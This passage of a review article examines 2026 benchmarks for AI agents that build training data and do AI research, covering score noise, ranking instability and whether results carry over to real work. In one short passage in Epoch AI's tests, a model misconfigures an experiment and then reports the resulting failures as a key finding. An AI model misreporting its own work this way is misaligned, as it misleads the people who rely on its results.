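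Writing a task costs little compared with training on it. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 in computation for each task used in reinforcement learning, so training on one bad task could waste far more than the task cost to write.

### Would an accepted task improve the model?

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the quality term's main assumption, that training on a task that brings out a weakness will help to fix it. The definition of coverage gives some reason to doubt this, because the judge checks only whether the new task put the target model in a position to make the listed decision. Suppose the model has the bad habit of trusting whichever source has the later timestamp. A task in which the later source happens to be right would count as covering that behaviour, but training on it would reinforce the habit. In the alert-email task, the target model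 is told that the latest update takes precedence, so the task would be poor training for a model with this habit.

Some of the listed behaviours are not weaknesses in the usual sense either. The target model solved the original email task every time, so its list cannot include a behaviour that made it fail an attempt.

Kulikov and colleagues provide the best evidence that selecting single items can produce better training data. They trained one copy of a small model on 1,300 accepted computer science questions and another on 1,300 from ordinary prompting. On a test of the harder, accepted kind of question, the first scored 0.632 and the second 0.500, compared with 0.366 before training. The first also did better on the ordinary questions (0.774 against 0.727). In law, where ordinary prompting produced questions that were too hard, the agent made them easier, and the resulting data worked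 better on an outside benchmark. These experiments support choosing items for their difficulty and general quality, but they didn't test whether items should target behaviours the model has already shown.

Fan and colleagues came closer to testing that. They compared training two models on command-line tasks built around the models' own failures with training them on tasks that an agent had made progressively harder without looking at those failures. On a separate benchmark, the models reached peak scores of 62.9% and 55.1% with the failure-based tasks, and 71.5% and 64.9% with the other tasks. The methods also differed in how they scheduled tasks during training, so the gap may not be due to targeting. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that targeting observed failures is the best way to choose training tasks.

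The benchmark's evidence is limited too. The quality averages rest on only five to ten usable tasks per agent, all derived from the same 24 originals. Claude Opus 5 is both analyst and judge, so if it misunderstands a behaviour when listing it, it may make the same mistake when looking for it later. None of the five agents is a Claude model, so the judge can't be favouring its own work. Language-model judges have proved unreliable on other open-ended work, and a comparison with human judges would show how often this one is wrong.

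Even perfect judgements of single items would miss how the items work together. A hundred good tasks may all teach the same skill, and Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a range of difficulties across the whole set. In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested 18 ways of scoring whole datasets before training and found none that reliably predicted the results in all six subjects. They also had 12 systems, most of them built on leading language models, turn textbooks and other source material into training examples. When they added these examples to a general training set for Llama 3.1 8B, the finance score rose and the mathematics score fell with every system's data.

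## Whether the scores separate one model from another

The data benchmarks of 2026 separate some strong agents from some weak ones, but they rarely show which of two close competitors is better. The gap between neighbouring agents is often smaller than the gap between two runs of the same agent, and several published rankings are based on a single run or a handful of successes. In two experiments, a change of settings shifted one agent's score by more than the full range of scores across models.

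### Sources of variation

A score depends not only on the model's ability but also on the choice of test questions, the randomness of training, the path the agent happens to take, the number of tries it can choose from, and its scaffold, reasoning effort and time limit.

The random seed alone can change scores considerably. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning runs that differed only in the seed, which set some of the initial parameters and the order of the data. The variance in scores between these runs was about twice the variance from the choice of test questions.

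Agents add randomness of their own to scores. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models in two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times per configuration. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Turning off random word choice did not remove the variation. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the differences grew into different solutions. On one expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which of two models looked better depended on the run. A Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 and then 0.70.

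Long research loops can make this worse. In *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), independent runs from the same starting point drifted further apart with every round, because the agents identified real improvements about as well as chance would. By the last round, the standard deviation between runs was 2.0 to 4.9 points. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of speeding up programs, shows a similar spread of 2.5 to 4.4 points. About a third of that variance came from timing differences when the same finished programs were measured again, and the rest came from the agent's search, though three runs are too few to establish these proportions.

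The scaffold can matter more than all of this. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 solved about twice as many tasks as DeepSWE-preview in a minimal scaffold (63.5% against 31.4%), but about the same number in a more elaborate one (34.9% against 34.4%).

### Standard errors and stable ranks

A standard error estimates how far a measured score typically lies from the value that endless repetition would give. For a model that solves a share *p* of *n* questions, it is:

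*SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)*

A score of 44% has a standard error of 5.0 points on 100 questions and 2.2 points on 500. The standard error of a difference between two scores is *√(SE₁² + SE₂²)*, which is about 7 points for two such scores on separate sets of 100 questions. A gap smaller than twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. When two models answer the same questions, some of the chance variation cancels, so the standard error of the difference is usually smaller.

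The standard error of an average over repeated runs is the standard deviation of the runs divided by the square root of the number of runs. A "±" after a score may refer to either quantity, and with three runs the standard deviation is 1.7 times as large as the standard error. Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation goes from half the measured value to more than six times it. A small ± may only mean that the three runs happened to score alike. To allow for this, a comparison of three runs with three others needs a gap of about 2.8 standard errors instead of two.

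Running the same questions more times does not reduce the error from the choice of questions. Adding questions still leaves it unknown what another run would have produced. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a statistical test correctly described two observed runs but could not establish that the two methods differed.

Small errors in scores can also make ranks unstable. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined a SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with 173 entries. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random from the benchmark's 500, with repeats allowed, and ranked the entries again each time. The two leaders, tied at 79.2%, came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws. The data were not sufficient to rank the 13 entries in the leading group. The team estimated that luck had raised the winning score by 0.9 points. Seven of the leaderboard's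 13 new records in 2025 beat the previous record by less than that.

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) argues that reporting a range of plausible ranks for each model has advantages over reporting a range for its score. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) concludes that close ranks often do not justify naming a winner.

Resampling tasks works for SWE-bench because an agent starts afresh on each one. On a benchmark that scores trained models, all the questions test one checkpoint from one run. A lucky run raises the scores on all of them together, so detecting it requires another run, and resampling the questions is not enough.

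### One task decides the order in AutoDataBench (Yuan)

Yuan and colleagues published the result of every run, so readers can check the comparisons. The ± values in their paper are the standard deviations of each model's best scores from three runs.

GPT-5.6-Sol leads the visible retrieval tests with 40.46 ± 1.32, and Kimi-3 follows with 40.07 ± 1.83. The gap is 0.39 points. Its standard error is:

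*√(1.32²/3 + 1.83²/3) = 1.30*

The 95% interval for the true difference is therefore about −3.2 to +4.0 points. If someone repeated the whole comparison, Kimi-3 would score higher roughly four times in ten.

On the knowledge task, Kimi-3 scored 60.60 ± 2.31 and Qwen-3.7-Max scored 50.37 ± 1.31. The gap of 10.2 points is 6.7 times its standard error of 1.53, and Kimi-3's worst run (58.0) scored higher than Qwen's best (51.4), so the difference is real, at least on these questions. Kimi-3's lead over second-placed GLM-5.2 is 3.0 points, or 2.2 standard errors, which is not enough to separate the two models with three runs each.

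The same approach works for all seven models at once. If they were equally good, their averages would still differ because of noise between runs, and the variation within each model's three runs indicates by how much.

| Task | Variance of the seven averages | Variance expected from noise alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.22 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Retrieval | 1.90 | 1.53 | 1.2 |
| Knowledge | 16.9 | 5.1 | 3.3 |

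If the models were equally good, the ratio would exceed 2.85 only 5% of the time. The ratio for the knowledge task is above that threshold, but those for tool use and retrieval are well below it, so the visible scores on those two tasks give no good evidence that the seven models differ.

Scores vary between runs even on the knowledge task, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 57.3, 43.9 and 44.0. With only one run, it could have ranked third or last. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) suggests that results should vary most on tasks at the edge of an agent's ability, because all runs succeed on easy tasks and fail on impossible ones. If that is right, the tasks best suited to comparing models also need the most runs.

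The overall score is the unweighted average of the three tasks, and the knowledge task affects it most because scores on that task vary the most. GLM-5.2 is second overall despite ranking fourth on tool use and sixth on retrieval. GPT-5.6-Sol is first on both of those tasks but third overall. Kimi-3, which is first overall, leads GPT-5.6-Sol by 1.83 points. The knowledge task contributes +2.17 points to that lead, and the other two tasks together contribute −0.33. Rescaling each task so that its lowest average becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1 would put GPT-5.6-Sol narrowly first, with 0.82 against Kimi-3's 0.79. The winner therefore depends on how the tasks are weighted, though the rescaled score is no better than the original because it magnifies differences that are mostly noise.

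GPT-5.6-Sol's last place on the hidden retrieval tests is much better supported than its first place on the visible ones. Its three hidden scores were 28.07, 25.75 and 24.63, which are three of the four lowest among all 21 runs. If the models were equally good, the chance that some model would have three of the four lowest scores is about 2%. GPT-5.6-Sol completed 17 rounds per run on average, while the others averaged 8 to 12, so it had more opportunities to fit its data to the visible tests. The experiment cannot separate the effect of these extra rounds from that of a difference in the model's strategy.

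Comparisons with the human expert are less reliable than those between agents, because Yuan and colleagues report no repeated runs for the expert or the baseline. GPT-5.6-Sol's retrieval average is 0.16 points below the expert's 40.62, but nobody knows what a second training run on the expert's data would score.

### The best of ten random draws

In Curation-Bench, where agents choose 10,000 examples for training a vision-language model, Claude Code scored 33.7 ± 0.3 and Codex scored 33.3 ± 0.2, each over three sessions. The gap of 0.4 has a standard error of *√(0.3²/3 + 0.2²/3) = 0.21*, so it is 1.9 standard errors, less than the 2.8 needed.

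The ± figures may be too small. Kang and colleagues report Codex's average and its lowest and highest scores, 33.0 and 33.5, so the third session must have scored about 33.4. The usual formula for a sample, which divides by one less than the number of sessions, gives a standard deviation of 0.26. Dividing by three gives 0.22, which is closer to the printed 0.2, and most of the other agents' figures show the same pattern. If the team did divide by three, the printed deviations are about a fifth too small, and the gap between the two agents shrinks to 1.6 standard errors.

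Claude Code's reported average, ± and range are inconsistent. The paper gives the range as 32.5 to 34.0, but three sessions with those extremes cannot average more than 33.5, and their standard deviation must be at least 0.75. The lower end may be a misprint for 33.5, which would fit both the average and the ±. If it is not, Claude Code's lead is even less certain.

The comparison with random selection needs a different correction. Each agent's score is the best of ten tries, so it includes some luck that the random sets' average of 31.9 does not. The expected best of ten random draws is about 1.54 standard deviations, of 0.3 points each, above that average:

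*31.9 + 1.54 × 0.3 = 32.4*

The best of the ten random sets that Kang and colleagues actually drew scored 32.5, and they rightly use it as the reference in their main comparison. Against that score, Claude Code's gain is 1.2 points rather than 1.8, which is still clearly better than luck. The gain for Kimi K2.5, the lowest-scoring agent, falls from 0.9 to 0.3, about the size of its standard error, so it may have done no better than luck.

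The same allowance should apply to the published selection methods. ICONS scored 33.3 without keeping the best of ten attempts. If its scores vary as much as those of random sets, the best of ten would be expected to score about 33.8, slightly above Claude Code's average. Another method, LESS, averaged 33.6 over three runs, but choosing its data once takes about as much computation as ten agent iterations. A fair comparison with equal computation is therefore a tie, with Claude Code at 33.7 and LESS at 33.6.

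Comparisons between models in the same scaffold also call for caution. Claude Code scored 34.2 in a single session with Sonnet 4.6, higher than in any of its three listed sessions with Opus 4.7. One session is far too little to show that Sonnet is better at choosing data, but a ranking based on single sessions would have placed it above Opus.

### One run per result in RSIBench-Data

Meng and colleagues ran each combination of agent and benchmark only once, so there is no measure of how much scores vary between runs. Readers can calculate a standard error only from the test questions.

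On the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the model trained by Claude Code with Opus 4.8 solved 46% and the one trained by Codex with GPT-5.6 Terra solved 42%. The 4-point gap has a standard error of 7.0 points if the errors are independent. Accounting for the shared tasks still doesn't show that the first model is better. Even if it solved every task the second did plus four more, two equally good models that differed on four tasks would split them 4–0 in one direction or the other one time in eight.

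On SWE-bench Multilingual, the checkpoint produced by Claude Code with Sonnet 5 scored 22%, and the one produced with Opus 4.8 scored 5%. The 17-point gap is 3.6 times its standard error of 4.7 points. Even in the least favourable case, where the two checkpoints solved entirely different tasks, a split as uneven as 22 to 5 would arise by chance less than 0.2% of the time. The two checkpoints clearly differ, but each model had only one run, so the scores don't show whether Sonnet 5 would usually produce a better checkpoint than Opus 4.8.

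Five of the six benchmarks test each question once, which allows 30 comparisons between pairs of agents. Only seven of the gaps exceed two standard errors, and four of those are on SWE-bench Multilingual. None is on SWE-bench Verified or GPQA, where the best and worst agents are 13 points apart. Four equally good checkpoints with independent errors would spread that far about a quarter of the time. (AIME asks each of its 30 problems four times, and the four answers are not independent, so the simple formula does not apply there.)

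Retesting the same checkpoint also changes its score. On GPQA, AIME and the command-line test, the official result differed from the selected checkpoint's search score by 3.89 points on average. Some scores rose, including GPT-5.6 Sol's, which went from 48.33% to 53.33% on AIME and from 15.73% to 20.22% on the command-line test. Many of the gaps between agents are no larger than these changes.

Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before acting, made a bigger difference than the choice of agent. When Meng and colleagues repeated the Sonnet 5 run on SWE-bench Verified at maximum instead of high effort, the official score rose from 35% to 52%. This 17-point gain is larger than the 13-point gap between the best and worst agents on the same benchmark, and it would have moved Sonnet 5 from third place to first. The average of the first four attempts also rose, from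 35.5% to 44.0%, so the improvement was not confined to one lucky checkpoint. Some of it may still be luck, because there was only one run at each setting. The maximum-effort run also spent $401.70 on training services, compared with $181.70 for the high-effort run.

In the main results, both Codex agents ran at maximum effort and both Claude agents ran at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, came first on four of the six benchmarks. The two companies' agents differed in scaffold and effort setting as well as model, so these results cannot show that GPT-5.6 Sol is the better model for this work.

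PostTrainBench also includes results from single runs. Rank and colleagues ran the frontier agents in their developers' own scaffolds three times each, but ran every other configuration only once to save computation. Later results suggest that a small lead on this benchmark means little. Gao and colleagues report 29.95 for their fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model and 29.52 for GLM-5.2, and describe their model as slightly ahead. On PostTrainBench-Lite, the smaller version of the test, GLM-5.2 leads by 56.37 to 53.29.

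### A few usable tasks in AutoDataBench (Luo)

The agents that write single training tasks scored between 0.097 and 0.184, but those averages depend on very few successes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the least productive agent, produced 5 usable tasks in 48 sessions (10.4%), and GPT-5.6-Sol, the most productive, produced 10 (20.8%). That difference of 10.4 percentage points is only 1.4 times its standard error of 7.3 points, assuming the sessions are independent. Kimi K3 ranks above GPT-5.6-Sol by 0.007, which is less than the 0.021 that one fully successful task adds to an agent's average.

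An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 10% and 20% would require about 200 sessions per agent. Those sessions should start from more than the present 24 original tasks, or the result will still depend heavily on which tasks the team picked.

A language model decides whether each task has defects and covers the right behaviours, which adds some noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that an average of 13.6% of judgements changed when a model graded the same answer again at a fairly random setting, and warns that this could reverse the order of models up to ten points apart on 100 questions. However, many of the changes would cancel out. If each is equally likely to raise or lower the score, the total moves by about *√13.6 = 3.7* points, so a ten-point gap would rarely reverse. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) likewise reports that a judge's inconsistency mainly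 affects individual items, while the choice of test questions matters more for overall ranks. Individual items matter a great deal in Luo and colleagues' benchmark because each agent has at most ten usable tasks.

When Luo and colleagues gave Kimi K3 180 minutes instead of 45, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, a gain too large to be explained by noise. The gain of 0.357 is four times the spread between the five agents and about four times its own standard error. The score rose in all three collections of tasks: from 0.31 to 0.56 on office workflows, from 0.06 to 0.44 on command-line work and from 0.18 to 0.62 on scientific computing. The cost of a usable task hardly changed, going from $11.88 to $12.62.

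The longer sessions also used maximum reasoning effort. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of effort from that of time, and claim only that the direction is clear. Running Kimi K3 for 45 minutes at maximum effort would separate the two. Either way, the standard ranking reflects what agents can do in 45 minutes, and a slower agent might overtake the others if it had three hours.

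### Noise or different strengths?

Rankings change from one kind of task to another on all these benchmarks. Luo and colleagues find that no agent leads more than one of their three collections. Qwen3.8-Max ranks first on command-line work but scores zero on office workflows. Meng and colleagues find a different winner on each of three software benchmarks. Both teams attribute this to real differences in strengths. Luo and colleagues advise choosing an agent separately for each field, and say the changing order supports testing in several fields.

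Models could plausibly have real specialities, because repairing corrupted examples, finding hard negatives and writing questions are different skills. The hidden retrieval results also show that a model can do consistently well on one measure and badly on another. If models do specialise, an overall average would hide the differences a user most needs to know about.

Noise would also change the ranks. Each agent has only 16 sessions per collection in AutoDataBench (Luo). Across all agents and collections, 40 of 240 sessions produced a usable task, or one in six. An agent with that rate in every collection would still produce no usable tasks in 16 sessions about 5% of the time. With 15 combinations of agent and collection, roughly one should have a zero by chance, so chance could explain Qwen3.8-Max's zero.

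The RSIBench-Data results are harder to dismiss. Opus 4.8 beat Sonnet 5 by 11 points on SWE-bench Verified and lost to it by 17 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a swing of 28 points. From the test questions alone, the standard error of that swing is 8.3. Yet a single lucky or unlucky run can also shift a score a long way, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 13-point drop between runs shows. A simple model makes the difficulty plain. The score of agent *a* on benchmark *b* in run *r* is:

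*Y_abr = μ + α_a + β_b + γ_ab + ε_abr*

Here *μ* is the overall average, *α* is how good the agent is in general, *β* is how easy the benchmark is, *γ* is the agent's particular strength on that benchmark, and *ε* is the luck of the run plus measurement error. The published table has only one run for each combination of agent and benchmark, so it shows *γ* and *ε* only as a sum, and no analysis of it can separate a particular strength from a lucky run. Repeated runs can, because a particular strength recurs from run to run.

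The most informative runs to repeat would be those of Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 on the two software benchmarks, at the same reasoning effort. If Opus kept winning on one and losing on the other over five runs each, the specialisation would be real, but if the order changed from run to run, the original reversal was probably noise. Repeating everything would not be very expensive by the standards of this field. Meng and colleagues list training fees totalling $2,488 for the 24 runs, so four more runs of each would cost about $10,000, plus fees for the agents' own models and for testing.

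The existing checkpoints could also be tested on more tasks without further training. Meng and colleagues used only 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Testing the selected checkpoints on the other 400 would cut the standard error to about 2.4 points. It would also remove the advantage an agent gains by choosing its checkpoint on the same tasks that determine its final score.

For AutoDataBench (Yuan), the number of runs needed depends on the gap that matters. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *Δ* between two agents whose runs have a standard deviation of *σ*, each agent needs roughly:

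*n = 16σ² / Δ²*

On retrieval, *σ* is about 2.1 points. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about eight runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes more than 70. Each run uses a GPU for up to a day. Few people would do that many runs to learn which of two nearly equal agents is better, so it is reasonable to report them as tied.

Some designs use fewer runs, with some loss of certainty. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes running each baseline three times and judging single runs of modified agents against the noise in the baselines. This assumes that the modifications leave the noise unchanged, which the team checked by repeating some of the modified agents' runs. The assumption would be risky when comparing different models, because the standard deviations in Yuan and colleagues' results on the knowledge task range from 0.5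 to 7.7 points.

Repeating training runs can also correct for choosing the best of several tries. The research agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) retrains its best result with new seeds and reports the average of those runs instead of the original score. *AutoScientists* (2026) requires a second seed only when an improvement is small enough to be noise. Either rule would suit the data benchmarks, since retraining on a finished dataset takes one more training job and no more work from the agent.

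An agent's best run sometimes matters more than its average. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) treats its tasks as a search for discoveries rather than a leaderboard, because one run with a new insight may be worth more than several dependable runs without one. On one task, Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the starting result by 0.8%, 0.5% and 0.9% in three runs and made it 0.3% worse in a fourth. A laboratory that can run an agent four times and keep the best result would care about the 0.9%. To compare agents this way, it would have to give each one four runs and confirm the winning result on data not used to choose it.

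## Whether benchmark results carry over to real research work

A high score on a data benchmark shows that an agent can improve one model on one set of tests, usually within a day. Research also involves deciding what is worth testing, noticing when an experiment has gone wrong and working out which results matter. Few studies have looked at whether agents that do well on benchmarks also do well at this wider work.

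### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI built a set of tasks from work its staff do regularly and ran two rounds of tests in autumn 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

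Epoch graded the models' work by hand against a rubric of the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. The score is the share of requirements met, and Epoch would be willing to hand a task over to a model that scored 100%. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

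Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports the November round, which again tested six models. None met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. But two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor in analysing a data centre, so the result depends partly on whose work sets the standard.

A model can meet 82% of the requirements on average and still fail every task, because a task fails if even one requirement is unmet. Some requirements are also harder than others, so the unmet 18% may contain much more than 18% of the difficult work.

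The 17-point gap is surprising because the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. In October, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the index by 169 to 166, but they tied on Epoch's tasks. Two pairs of models are too few to estimate how well the index predicts this kind of work, but they suggest that a tie or a small lead on the index is a poor guide to which model would be more useful to Epoch.

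The 17-point gap between the two models is uncertain because scores vary across tasks as well as across runs. Suppose there are 11 tasks, as in October, and the difference between the models has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. The average difference then has a standard error of 25/√11 ≈ 7.5 points, so the gap is probably real. If the standard deviation is 35 points, the standard error is 10.6 points, and chance could easily explain the gap.

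Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task before the October results, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The finding that no model met the standard on any task therefore doesn't cover this easy task.

The tasks all come from Epoch, and its own staff decided what counted as good enough. Whether a chart is too cluttered is partly a matter of taste, and another employer might accept work that Epoch would send back. The ban on human help also makes the test harder than most jobs, where a new employee can ask questions or revise a draft.

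### Research without a score to follow

Hong found that models in the research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

In the October round, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text they may produce) so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Hong and colleagues attribute the failures to a flaw in the setup.

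An agent could hardly make this mistake in AutoDataBench (Yuan) or RSIBench-Data, because their designers write the evaluation and set its limits. When an agent damages its own training data, the target model's score usually drops, which strongly suggests that something is wrong. In Epoch's task, the faulty setup produced a result that looked interesting, and the agent had no outside score to signal a problem.

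Relying on a first attempt also does less harm in a benchmark than in real research. An agent with ten or twenty rounds has an obvious reason to try again, and the program keeps track of which attempt was best. A researcher writing a plan has to decide without a score whether the first draft is good enough. An agent that prefers its own work to something better will often get this decision wrong.

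This probably explains part of the pattern in Epoch's results, where models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement. It also suggests that a benchmark with a fixed evaluation tends to overstate how well an agent would do research alone. Such a benchmark may better predict how the agent would do when a researcher designs the experiments and checks the results.

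### Other tests of professional work

GDPx, another broad test, ranks the two leading models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they consider it bad at software engineering. The test's 206 tasks, made with 14 specialist data companies, cover 11 fields, including quantitative trading, chip design and AI research. Its designers chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to be most valuable, whereas Epoch chose work that its own staff do. Both rankings could be right for the work they cover.

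The Remote Labor Index measures agents against paying clients' standards, using freelance projects that range from architecture to data analysis. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project, and count how often the agent's is at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. The newer models also had better scaffolds, which may account for some of the increase. Like Epoch's study, the index shows that models still fail most professional assignments when the whole result has to be acceptable, but their success rate is rising quickly.

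A data benchmark covers only a small part of an AI researcher's job. Epoch AI lists more than sixty tasks, in six categories, that make up research at a leading AI company, and rates how far current AI automates each one from 0 to 5. The list is rough because it comes from published literature and brainstorming, and the ratings are Epoch's own judgement. Improving a training set for a given model and test would account for only a few of these tasks.

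### Comparing agents with human experts

An agent's score is easier to interpret if people have done the same task under the same conditions. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from METR, makes this comparison on seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering. The tasks include speeding up a fine-tuning script, writing a fast GPU program, and using small experiments to predict the best settings for a large model.

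Each task comes with a working but poor starting solution, computing hardware and a way to measure the score. The team rescaled the scores so that the starting solution gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference in 24%.

Whether the agents or the experts did better depended on how much time they had, so a claim that an agent "beats experts" is incomplete without a time limit. With two hours per task, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. Agents could write and test solutions much faster than people, but people made better use of extra time.

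These results describe models that are two years old. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reduced the comparison with people to a single measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long people with relevant expertise usually take. The best model then available had a horizon of about 50 minutes. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

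One difficulty with using longer tasks is the amount of expert time they require. The 71 expert attempts in *RE-Bench* add up to 568 hours. The same number of attempts at week-long tasks would take 2,840 hours, and the models might have improved before the experts finished.

Another approach is to measure how much a model helps people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, a task much like one in *RE-Bench*. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

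Random assignment makes this good evidence that the newer model helped more on that task. But the pilot used a single task with a clear measure of success, and it compared the newer model with another recent model, not with people working unaided. It also counted only active human time, whereas much of the time in a real project may be spent waiting for training runs.

None of the data benchmarks has a human comparison as thorough as the one in *RE-Bench*. AutoDataBench (Yuan), for instance, uses a reference dataset for each task as its "expert", so nobody knows how a group of specialists would do with the same 24 hours, helper models and feedback.

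### From small models to large ones

Researchers test data on small models because training large ones is expensive. A method is useful to a laboratory only if its advantage holds on large models too. AutoData, Meng and colleagues' search for text-selection rules, tests this directly.

The starting pool was ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents that NVIDIA had already cleaned and balanced. A rule could select about 14 million of them, or 2.6%. Three language models each proposed 200 rules to improve the prediction of unseen text and 200 to improve the average score on 22 language tasks. Each rule was tested by training a 125-million-parameter model for about ten minutes.

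The best rule from each search then selected data for models of five sizes, with three training runs per size. The table gives the error in predicting unseen text, in bits per byte (lower is better).

| Parameters | Random selection | Best rule for unseen text | Best rule for language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.9484 | 0.9475 | 0.9529 |
| 286 million | 0.8477 | 0.8473 | 0.8474 |
| 537 million | 0.7806 | 0.7802 | 0.7791 |
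| 897 million | 0.7346 | 0.7349 | 0.7334 |
| 1.38 billion | 0.7055 | 0.7065 | 0.7064 |

The paper's claim that AutoData is significantly better than every rival at the first four model sizes holds only if one takes the better of the two rules at each size. The rule for unseen text did best on the smallest model but had lost its advantage by 897 million parameters. The rule for language tasks did worse than random selection on the smallest model but had the lowest error at 537 million and 897 million. An agent that judged the rules only by the smallest model's error would have discarded the one that worked better on those larger models.

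All the gains over random selection were below 0.2%, and neither rule helped at 1.38 billion parameters. On the language tasks, the second rule scored 0.273 at the largest size, while random selection scored 0.261. Meng and colleagues found none of these gains statistically significant.

AutoData had more success against filters designed by people, but these were a weak comparison. Models trained on data from three such filters predicted unseen text worse than models trained on randomly selected data at every size, probably because NVIDIA had already removed most of the poor material. The largest model in the test was also only 11 times the size of the smallest, and leading laboratories train much larger ones. Strong models may be harder to improve, as Kimi K2.6's failed attempt to improve itself suggests. A gain on a small target model is therefore better evidence that an agent can run a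 useful search than that a laboratory should adopt the dataset it found.

### Laboratories' accounts of their own progress

If agents were already doing much of the work of AI research, we might expect laboratories to progress faster. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

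A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The two statements may refer to different periods or measures. AI could also help a great deal without making the index rise faster if further progress was becoming harder at the same time.

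METR independently assessed research acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026. Linford's (2026) newsletter, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that evaluators estimated the company's pace had doubled. This account is second-hand, and a doubling at one company would not show that the same had happened at another.

None of these statements confirms or refutes a data benchmark, because a laboratory's speed depends on every part of its work. If agents make a share *f* of a project *s* times faster and leave the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by:

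*Speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)*

If data work takes up 20% of a project and agents do it ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.22 times faster. Even instant data work would raise this to only 1.25. Google DeepMind's steady progress is therefore compatible with agents that are excellent at data work. Conversely, faster progress at Anthropic could come from better coding tools, more computing power or new ideas from its staff, with no contribution from the skills that data benchmarks measure.

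A laboratory that uses AI also has to estimate how fast it would have worked without it. METR's pilot avoided that problem by randomly assigning people to models, but only for a task short enough to finish in a day.
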